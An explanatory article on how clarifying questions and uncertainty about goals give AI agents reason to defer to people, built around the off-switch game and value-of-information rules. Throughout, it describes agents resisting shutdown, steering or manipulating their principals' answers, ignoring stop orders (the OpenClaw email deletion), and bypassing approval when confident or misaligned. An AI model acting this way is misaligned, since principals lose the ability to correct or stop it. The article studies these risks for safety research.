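# Clarifying questions as a source of deference and corrigibility in AI agents, and the risk of manipulated answers

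## What asking, deferring and being correctable mean

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks to learn what a person wants before acting on that person's behalf. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as deleting files, sending messages or running code, instead of only producing text. Its principal is the person whose purposes it should serve and whose answers it seeks. Asking first heads off misunderstandings, and over the past decade a number of researchers have also considered how it might help people keep control of very capable AI systems. They argue, roughly, that an agent that wants whatever its principal wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason of its own to ask before acting and to accept the answer, even when the answer is to stop.

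These misunderstandings can be ordinary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses all the files on it, and lists clarifying questions among the remedies. A written objective can also go wrong when it is understood correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Its designer wanted a clean floor, but the reward gave the robot no reason to find that out.

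### Asking, waiting for approval, stopping

An agent that "checks with the user" may be doing one of several things. It may ask what the principal wants before it has a plan, and the answer can be something the agent never thought of. It may show a plan and wait for approval, which mostly limits the principal to saying yes or no. Or it may stop on command while it is already working, which requires the principal to notice the problem and speak up.

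Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often these behaviours occurred across half a million completed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Of the stops the agent initiated, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 11% to get approval before acting, and 35% to offer a choice between approaches. When the agent offers a choice, the principal decides, but the agent selects the options. Interruptions by users were counted separately. Newer users interrupted on about 5% of turns and experienced users on about 9%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests it has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also did the categorising.

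An accident in February 2026 shows that an agent can display one of these behaviours without the others. Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program condenses the earlier conversation to save space. Her instruction to wait was lost, and the agent started deleting emails. It continued after she told it to stop three times within about two minutes, so she ran to the computer and halted it by hand. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

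A clarifying question would not have helped Yue at the outset, because her instruction was clear. The agent apparently failed to wait because it forgot that instruction. It is less clear why the orders to stop had no effect, but remembering the first instruction better would not have made the agent more likely to obey the later ones.

Deference means letting the principal's decision settle what the agent does, even when the agent expected a different decision. An aide who asks a minister twenty questions about a speech and then writes the speech he would have written anyway has asked but not deferred. An aide who follows the minister's answers only where they match his own draft does not defer either, though nobody could tell until he and the minister first disagreed.

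A soldier who obeys every order and never asks about one defers completely, but he will carry out a misheard order as promptly as one he heard correctly. His officers can stop a mistake only if they notice it in time. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it intends its models to have, asks for openness to oversight, which it distinguishes from blind obedience. It asks that the model not undermine people who legitimately act as a check on it, for example by instructing it to stop. A soldier who refuses an order on grounds of conscience, but does not resist when his officers relieve him of duty, would seem to meet that standard.

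The salesman asks, "You do want your family to be safe, don't you?", and when the customer says yes, he writes up an order for an alarm. He asked a question and acted on the reply, so he passes the tests that the aide and the soldier fail. The problem is that he asked a leading question, one whose wording or setting makes a particular answer more likely, regardless of the truth.

### Corrigibility and manipulation

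The standard term for an agent that people can correct is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that they require, at a minimum, of such an agent:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
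4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent that it creates has to be corrigible too.

The list requires much more than obedience. The silent soldier meets the first criterion but may well fail the third, if he sees a broken radio and says nothing because nobody ordered him to report it. Soares and colleagues think that agents will not meet these criteria by default. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal, so it has an incentive to resist correction, including by misleading the people who might correct it.

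The second criterion matters most for clarifying questions. An agent that steers the answers it gets is not corrigible, however often it asks. If it can choose what the programmers will say, it can obey them and still do what it would have done anyway, so its obedience gives them no control.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate the point with a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. It can prolong the conversation by ignoring a request to stop, say by opening a new chat window, or by steering the conversation so that the person never asks to stop. A rule that only required obedience would prohibit ignoring the request but not steering the conversation. Carey and Everitt also note that the word "attempt" in the second criterion makes corrigibility partly a matter of the agent's intentions, which are harder to test than its behaviour.

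What counts as manipulation is itself in dispute. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find no consensus definition, and describe four considerations on which existing definitions draw:

- incentive: whether the system earns more reward in training by changing the person;
- intent: whether its behaviour comes from something like planning towards that change;
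- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the influence;
- harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

A person can be manipulated without being harmed. The salesman gains from the sale, he chose his words to get it, and his customer may not notice their effect on her. Yet she might have bought the alarm anyway and been glad of it. He still seems to have manipulated her, since the fault lies in how he got his answer. People also disagree about harm in real cases. Carroll and colleagues mention organ-donor forms that register people unless they opt out. Such forms greatly increase registration by relying on inertia, which can be seen as beneficial manipulation or as a harm to autonomy.

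Manipulation can mean that an agent influences its principal's answer because it stands to gain from that answer, and that the influence works by escaping her notice or exploiting a weakness in how she decides. This definition excludes persuasion, in which she knows that the agent is trying to change her mind and can weigh its reasons. It also excludes a leading question that the agent asks by accident, although the lack of intent doesn't make her answer any better as evidence.

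Soares and colleagues reject penalising manipulation as a fix, because an agent that still stands to gain from misleading people will search for ways to do it that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that never had the incentive. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal would be enough. Their example is a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximise inner satisfaction, which is the part its programmers got wrong.

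### Expected value and updating

The argument for asking relies mainly on two ideas from decision theory. The first is expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent with the untidy desktop thinks it 70% likely that its principal wants her old files gone, and 30% likely that she wants them kept in a folder. If deletion is worth 10 points to her when she wants it and −100 when she does not, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. Moving the files to a folder is worth perhaps 5 points either way, so it is the better choice even though she probably wants them deleted.

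Bayesian updating is the rule for revising such probabilities given new evidence. The agent multiplies the current probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the agent sees the principal drag one old file into a folder, which people who want to keep their files do 80% of the time and people who want them gone do 10% of the time. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that she wants the files kept rises from 30% to about 77%.

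The same rule explains why the salesman learns nothing from his question. If every customer says yes whether or not she wants an alarm, a yes is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the probability that she wants one.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined these ideas in a model they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most later writers call an assistance game. It has two players, a human (the principal) and a robot (the agent). Only the principal knows her goal, but both players know how probable each possible goal was at the start, and each can see what the other does. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the principal's actual goal.

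The agent shares the principal's reward without taking on her tastes. A robot that watches someone stumble towards the kitchen each morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Its objective is always that things go well by her standards, and it learns what that involves. The relation between employer and employee that economists study looks similar, but employees have desires of their own, and the employer has to design incentives around them. In an assistance game, the only obstacle is that one player knows something the other does not. The principal therefore gains by teaching and the agent by learning, so the designer need not add either as a separate goal.

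A principal's behaviour, including her spoken answers, is evidence about her goal because she acts on that goal at least roughly, which makes some actions more likely under one goal than under another. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft that helps build a house without seeing the design, which is one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. In one episode, the assistant builds stone walls one block too tall. The human breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest of the extra row. In tests with a simulated human, the pair completed about 80% of the house on average, with the human taking 158 building actions. The simulated human working alone completed 71% and took 200. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats the press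 of an off switch as information about what the principal wants.

A principal who knows that the agent is watching may do something slightly worse for herself in order to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that inferred she only wanted paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but gains 3.2, provided the robot infers that it should make 50 of each. To infer correctly, the agent needs a fairly accurate model of how people choose.

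Common ways of training AI models do not use assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast these games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that human raters prefer. They argue that when raters judge single responses, the training discourages the model from asking a clarifying question or hedging. It can also reward a model for fooling the raters, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on what the principal really wants, not on what she can be led to approve.

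The game is hard to play well even when the players' interests are perfectly aligned. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the two players start without a common language and the assistant has to work out what the human's actions mean. It gives efficient methods that in the long run secure 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false. In this model the human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. The agent in the 2016 game cannot alter the human's goal either.

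Real principals misspeak and lack facts that the agent has, and the way an agent asks a question can affect what they say and perhaps what they want. An agent that learns enough may also run out of things to ask. So the question is whether uncertainty about the goal gives an agent lasting and honest reasons to ask and to accept the answer.

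## Why an agent unsure of its goal gains by asking first

The simplest model in which an agent can ask before it acts is the off-switch game, a small assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built to find out when a machine has a reason to leave its own off switch working. The agent has one plan in mind and doesn't know how good that plan would be for its principal. She does know, but she can't write down everything she cares about in a form that the agent could simply look up. The agent moves first and has three options:

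1. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or otherwise going around her.
2. It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the agent off.
3. It can switch itself off.

Let U stand for what the plan is worth to her, measured against the agent being off, which counts as 0. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
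|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent has to choose without knowing U, so it compares expected values. Its incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E[ ] is the expected value under the agent's own probabilities, and π(U) is the probability that the principal lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. The agent gains by waiting when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, it does better to decide without her, acting if the plan's expected value is positive and switching itself off if it is negative.

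*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent could hand a decision to a person, even if there is no physical switch. For example, a programming agent is playing the game when it requests permission to run a command.

### Deleting old files

In a simpler version of the untidy desktop, an agent finds a batch of old files it could delete. Deleting them is worth +10 to the principal if she needs none of them and −30 if she needs even one. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The agent puts the probability that she needs none at 0.8.

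Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. This is more than the 0 from doing nothing, so an agent that couldn't ask would delete the files. If it asks and she answers reliably, she approves the good deletions and stops the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain from asking is therefore Δ = 8 − 2 = 6.

Those 6 points come from the harm she prevents, a 20% chance of losing 30. If a more pessimistic agent thought there was only a 50% chance that she needs none of the files, deletion would be worth −10 on average, so without asking it would leave them alone. Asking would then be worth 5 on average, all of it from deletions that she wanted and the agent would otherwise not have made.

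The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident about its goal. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.6 and asking 9.9, so Δ is only 0.3, but it stays positive for any probability short of certainty.

The example has only two possible outcomes, but its reasoning mostly applies when there are more. Wängberg and colleagues show that, whatever the agent believes about U, its best move depends only on how likely the plan is to be good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how likely the principal is to choose correctly in each case.

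### Why free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result in Theorem 1. If the principal lets a plan go ahead exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her, the gain from waiting, Δ, is never negative. If the agent also thinks the plan could be good or bad, Δ is positive, so waiting is the single best move.

The proof is short. With such a principal, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, which is the better of the two in every case. Without her, the agent has to pick one option for all cases at once. Picking case by case can't do worse on average, because it always includes the possibility of picking the same option every time. The size of the gain is

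Δ = min(expected loss that she prevents, expected gain that she permits)

which in the file example is the smaller of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Decision theorists knew this comparison well before anyone applied it to off switches. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that someone who maximises expected utility (the expected value, to her, of the outcomes) should never turn down free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

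Good's proof allows any number of acts and any number of answers. For each act and each answer, work out how much of the act's expected value comes from the cases in which that answer would arrive. Here is the result for the files:

| | She says yes | She says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that decides first has to choose a whole row and gets the best row total, which is 2. An agent that asks first can choose the best entry in each column and gets 8. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the entry for act j and answer k, then

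Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> f(j, k) ≥ max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the answer. The agent therefore gains nothing from a question whose answer couldn't change what it does.

### A veto that carries no information

Uncertainty alone doesn't give the agent a reason to wait. An agent that is unsure of its reward and can't learn more about it behaves as if the average reward were certain. In the file example, it deletes, just as it would if it knew that deletion was worth 2. The principal gives the agent a reason to wait because her choice depends on U.

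To isolate this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the principal with a random event that lets the plan go ahead with some fixed probability. Suppose an automatic system approves 80% of requests at random, as often as the principal would approve deleting the files. Waiting for it is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, less than the 2 points from acting, so Δ = −0.4 and the agent has a small reason to go around the system. Since both approvers say yes equally often, the 6.4-point difference between them comes entirely from the connection between the principal's answers and her interests.

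An agent therefore has reason to protect itself against lightning but not against a principal who knows what she wants. If the principal approves every request without reading it, the agent neither gains nor loses by asking her before it acts.

An agent that is certain about U gains nothing by asking, even if the principal never makes mistakes. It already knows whether the plan is good, so Δ is at most 0, and any chance that she will decide wrongly makes Δ negative. A conventional agent that takes its written objective for granted is roughly in this position.

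### From a veto to an open question

If the principal vetoes the deletion, the agent learns that its plan was bad but not what would have been better. Suppose that moving the files to a backup drive is worth 5 to her if she needs any of them and 1 if she doesn't. Without asking, the agent would still delete them, because moving them is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 on average, while deleting them is worth 2. If it asks what she wants done with them, it can delete them when she says "delete" and move them when she says "move", which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 on average. That is 7 points more than deleting without asking, compared with a gain of 6 from the veto.

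Good's theorem applies to this case unchanged, but it assumes that the agent can list the acts and answers in advance. The principal might reply that the files belong to her sister, which would suggest a plan the agent had never considered. A new option doesn't hurt an agent that can still choose the old ones. But the agent can't account for an option it hasn't thought of, so it will probably undervalue open-ended questions.

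An open question also leaves the final choice with the agent. In the off-switch game, the principal's decision takes effect, but her answer to an open question only gives the agent evidence, which it uses to pick the act that looks best. If her answers are reliable, the agent will pick the act she asked for, so the two arrangements lead to the same outcome.

The principal can also give the agent much more than a single answer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the principal send a set of preferences before the agent decides anything. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent uses these comparisons to estimate her taste and how uncertain that estimate is, then chooses among the usual three options for a new recipe. Benavoli et al. prove that deferring remains optimal if the principal is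 rational and the agent is still somewhat uncertain. A long conversation may make her final veto less useful, but the agent still has no reason to remove it.

If an agent makes its principal choose between two options she can't rank, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the agent will then conclude that she makes mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer. They propose modelling her preferences as incomplete, so that the agent can accept "I can't choose between these" as an answer.

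### What the argument needs

For an agent to gain by asking and then accepting the answer, the argument relies on seven premises:

1. The agent's goal is the principal's good.
2. The agent is uncertain whether its plan serves that goal.
3. Her answer tracks the truth, so that she agrees to plans that are good for her and stops those that are bad. If the agent is already confident, even rare mistakes on her part can make Δ negative.
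4. She knows enough to judge the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the agent may have information that she lacks, it sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play even though she is perfectly rational.
5. The agent has no better source. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.
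6. Asking costs little, both in her time and in delay.
7. The agent does not control the answer. An agent that can get a yes whenever it wants one learns as little from it as the alarm salesman learned from his customers.

A designer can try to build the right goal and the uncertainty into the agent. The other premises depend at least partly on the principal and the situation, so they may hold for some questions but not others.

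The argument also assumes that the agent wants free information. Good proved that an agent does if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that real agents may not meet these conditions.

### Agents that would rather not know

One departure is to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth's example is risk-weighted expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this rule because she thinks it fits many people's preferences better than ordinary expected utility. One version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring makes any probability below 1 smaller, so uncertain gains count for less.

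By this rule, deleting the files is worth −30 + 0.8² × 40 = −4.4, so the agent leaves them alone. Now suppose that it could ask, with no loss of value, whether the files come from a finished project. Suppose also that the answer is yes for half the batches that the principal doesn't need and a quarter of the batches that she does. After a yes, the probability that she needs none of the files rises to about 89%. Deletion is then worth about 1.6 by the same rule, so the agent deletes them. After a no, it leaves them alone.

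Before asking, however, the agent foresees that asking would lead to a 5% chance of deleting files she needs and a 40% chance of a good deletion. It values that prospect at −30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.4² × 10, or about −1.3, which is worse than the 0 it gets by leaving the files alone. So it prefers not to ask, even though asking carries no penalty and the answer would be true, because a yes would lead it to take a risk that it now rejects. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would ask, because the answer raises its expected value from 2 to 2.5.

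Agents that use a range of probabilities when they lack the evidence for an exact one can also run into trouble. Suppose an agent is exactly 80% confident that the principal doesn't need the first batch of files, but has no idea about a second, unrelated batch, so its probability there ranges from 0 to 1. The agent is cautious and judges each act by the worst probability in its range. Without asking, it would delete the first batch, for an expected 2 points. If the principal tells it only whether the two batches are alike, either answer makes the probability for the first batch depend on the probability for the second, so the range for the first also becomes 0 to 1. The agent would then leave the files alone and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would rather not hear the answer. The question is odd, but it shows that a true answer can leave such an agent worse off by its own standards.

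Neth's third case is an agent that maximises expected utility but isn't certain that it will update correctly. He thinks a sensible agent should have this doubt. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent is a physical system whose memory can fail, as it did in the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. However small the chance of a wrong update, there is some situation in which the agent maximises expected utility by refusing free information.

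This does less damage to Theorem 1 than it may seem, at least where the principal has a veto and uses it reliably. Waiting then gives the agent the better of U and 0 in every possible case, so it is at least as good as acting however the files turn out. An agent can therefore have reason to wait even if it doesn't maximise expected utility. The risk-averse agent that refused to ask about the finished project values waiting for a reliable veto at 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so it waits. The agent also doesn't have to update correctly if the principal's decision takes effect by itself. Neth connects the problem of unwanted information to a reading of the game in which the agent hears the answer and then still decides what to do. That is the usual situation after a clarifying question, so his objection applies more to questions than to off switches.

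Graves gives a partial reply for questions too in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, which extends Good's result to agents that receive uncertain evidence and update by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more general rule. This helps an agent that isn't sure what it heard, but not one that doubts whether it will follow any updating rule.

Benavoli and colleagues also tested approximate updating in their signalling-game study by simulating 1,000 principals who each sent 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only one best estimate of the principal's utility never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty, some much more crudely than others, differed little in how often they acted, did nothing or deferred. So an agent with imperfect updating can still defer in ordinary cases, although a simulation can't restore the guarantee that Neth says is missing.

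A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid unusual decision rules if those rules make agents less safe. He replied that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their agents to do the same, so the restriction would have a real drawback. Designers might reasonably accept that drawback, but they can't choose to make exact updating feasible.

His other main argument is that an agent can value information, as Good's theorem requires, and still not defer to someone whose answers may be misleading. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking outright is worth 40 and deferring to a reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, deferring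 becomes worse than booking. At 2%, Rob would still be willing to listen, since listening does no harm, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth grants that ignoring Alice may be reasonable if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from getting the agent's objective exactly right, and getting those probabilities right is presumably just as hard. His example is an agent confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. Even if agents nearly always deferred, one exception of that kind could have irreversible effects.

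### An agent already on the principal's side

All these agents count the principal's good as their own payoff. Suppose instead training has produced an agent that cares only about free disk space, so deletion is worth 10 to it whether or not she needs the files. She would still refuse one time in five, so waiting is worth 8 to this agent and acting is worth 10. Δ is then −2, which gives the agent a reason to delete the files without asking her.

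Soares and colleagues expect the same of almost any goal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare wouldn't entirely remove the incentive if the agent regards that goal as settled. Such a goal would rule out destroying people, but not quietly making sure that they never use their veto. Clark accepts that an agent's uncertainty about its objective reverses the incentive, under the conditions that the off-switch result requires.

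Uncertainty helps only if the principal's answer bears on what the agent is uncertain about. The drug-testing system in Soares and colleagues' example had no doubts about its goal, so an order to stop would give it no useful information. The uncertainty can be about facts rather than values. The agent with the old files may know exactly how much the principal would mind losing one and be unsure only which ones she still uses, and the same calculation applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knew the principal's utility function perfectly could still do something disastrous if it lacked a fact that she knew.

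In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) calls getting an agent to pursue a person's good in the first place "a difficult open problem", and it is a large part of what people mean by aligning AI. The off-switch game therefore supports only a limited claim, that designers who had given an agent the right goal, and suitable uncertainty about it, would not have to add deference as a separate rule. It doesn't explain how to make a misaligned agent defer.

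Designers might only partly succeed in aligning an agent. In the file example, suppose the agent gives weight w to the principal's good and the remaining 1 − w to free disk space. When she needs the files, deleting them is worth −30w + 10(1 − w) to the agent. This is negative if w is above 0.25, so the agent would then want her to stop it. If losing the files harmed her by only 3 points instead of 30, w would have to be above about 0.77. Such an agent would welcome her veto when she has much more at stake than it does, but would have a reason to avoid asking about smaller harms.

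## When a question is worth its cost

Good's theorem applies to free information, but a principal has to stop what she is doing to read a question and answer it. An agent that wants what is good for her should count that against asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule that an agent can apply before each question q:

ask if VoI(q) − c > 0

Here c is the question's cost to the principal, and VoI(q), the value of information, is how much the agent expects to gain by choosing after it hears the answer instead of choosing now. If VoI(q) exceeds c for several questions, the agent asks the one with the largest difference. If no question meets this condition, the agent acts on what it already believes.

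In the file example, a reliable answer gains 30(1 − p) points over deleting without asking, where p is the agent's probability that the principal needs none of the files. If the question costs 0.5, the agent should ask at p = 0.8, where it gains 6. It stops asking once p passes about 0.983. (When p is below 0.75 the agent would leave the files alone if it couldn't ask, so the gain is 10p instead, and below 0.05 it leaves them alone without asking.)

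At the upper cutoff, there is still a 1 in 60 chance that the agent destroys something she needs. The agent accepts this risk because she would lose 30 points to sixty questions, as much as she would lose from the one mistake they would prevent. The risk it tolerates is always the points she loses per question divided by the points she loses from the harm. If she lost 3,000 points when a file was destroyed, the agent would keep asking until the risk fell to 1 in 6,000.

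### What an interruption costs

The figure of 0.5 was an assumption, and a real agent would find it hard to estimate. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of timing in long tasks, cites older research on how hard it is for people to recover from a badly timed interruption. The same question may therefore be more disruptive now than in ten minutes.

The principal may also be supervising several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks some detail of its task, and it can search old records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the detail, or ask her. The model assigns separate penalties to interrupting her, to the time she spends answering, and to every period in which a task stays unfinished.

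Whether an agent should ask a person for help depends on more than how uncertain it is. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an equally uncertain agent with none, because it can work while it waits for her answer. Which question she should answer first depends on which other agents are waiting. In one example, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. She should answer A first. If a third agent joins that can get its answer only from her, she should answer B first and let A search, since A will probably succeed and she can then help the third agent. Wang and colleagues' scheduling method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut total costs in simulations by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

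A careful agent therefore asks less when its principal is busy. If a question about the files loses her 2 points instead of 0.5, the agent deletes them without asking when p is above about 0.933, and the risk it tolerates rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15.

### Confidence, information and value

A simpler rule, to keep asking until the agent's confidence in its best option reaches a fixed level such as 95%, ignores what is at stake. At p = 0.96, an agent following this rule deletes the files without asking, though the answer is worth 1.2 points and the question costs 0.5. If losing a file harmed the principal by only 3 points, the same agent would still ask at p = 0.9, where the answer is worth 0.3 points, less than the cost of asking.

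Dong and colleagues show the difference between a value rule and a confidence threshold in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In their animal example, the value-rule agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" with 55% confidence. An agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17. In their medical example, the threshold agent would have stopped at the ninth question and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-rule agent asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

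Another common approach is to choose the question that reduces uncertainty most. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when the agent is sure. A question's information gain is the amount it is expected to reduce entropy. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, describes a system that has several language models answer a user's query before and after a simulated clarification. The system then picks the question after which their answers vary least.

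Information gain can favour useless questions. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the principal doesn't need the files and has no idea whether she made them on her laptop or her desktop computer. Her answer about the computer would yield 1 bit of information, and her answer about needing the files about 0.72 bits. An agent that maximises information gain would ask about the computer, even though the answer doesn't affect whether it should delete the files. *SAILOR* (2026) multiplies information gain by a weight for how much the unknown matters. At the standard setting, the weight ranges from 0.5 to 1. That would be enough to put the useful question first here, but an irrelevant question still keeps half its score.

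The value rule needs more accurate estimates than other rules do, because the agent must predict what it would do after each possible answer and how good the result would be. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It lost when the cost per question was high. At 0.20, the highest cost tested, an agent that asked nothing outscored it by about one point. With accurate estimates, the rule can't do worse on average than never asking, so the agent presumably overestimated the value of the answers. The models' stated probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnoses than for animals.

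### How REVOIR decides

The most developed version of the value rule for language models is REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built on the assistance game. It needs no training. A user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or one of its remakes. REVOIR then does the following:

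1. A language model lists five things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. The rescaled scores serve as the agent's probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each of the five meanings. The weighted average of these ratings, minus any cost, is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each meaning, updates its probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
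4. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it answers.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 40% chance that he means the 1994 remake. An answer scores 1 if it names the right actor and 0 if not. If the agent answers now and assumes the user means the 1947 film, its expected score is 0.6. If it asks first, its expected score is 1 minus the cost of asking, so it asks if that cost is less than 0.4.

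In this test, REVOIR's penalty for a message depends on its number of words, and messages below a set limit have no penalty. This accounts for reading and typing but not for the interruption, which Wang and colleagues penalize separately. REVOIR plans only one question ahead, because planning a whole conversation exactly would take too much computation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user and scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an agent that answered immediately scored 0.495, and one that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions and 0.553 with five to six. A version that maximised information gain instead never reached 0.54, even with nine questions.

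REVOIR only slightly outperformed ordinary prompting on this model. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides for itself when to ask, scored 0.541 with about four questions. Sampling ReAct twenty times and choosing among the results raised the score to 0.564, but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat every version of ReAct.

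The gap was wider in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Some versions of REVOIR had the profiles of a group of "seen" users in their prompt as examples:

| Agent | Seen users | Unseen users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
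| Policy trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences already | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

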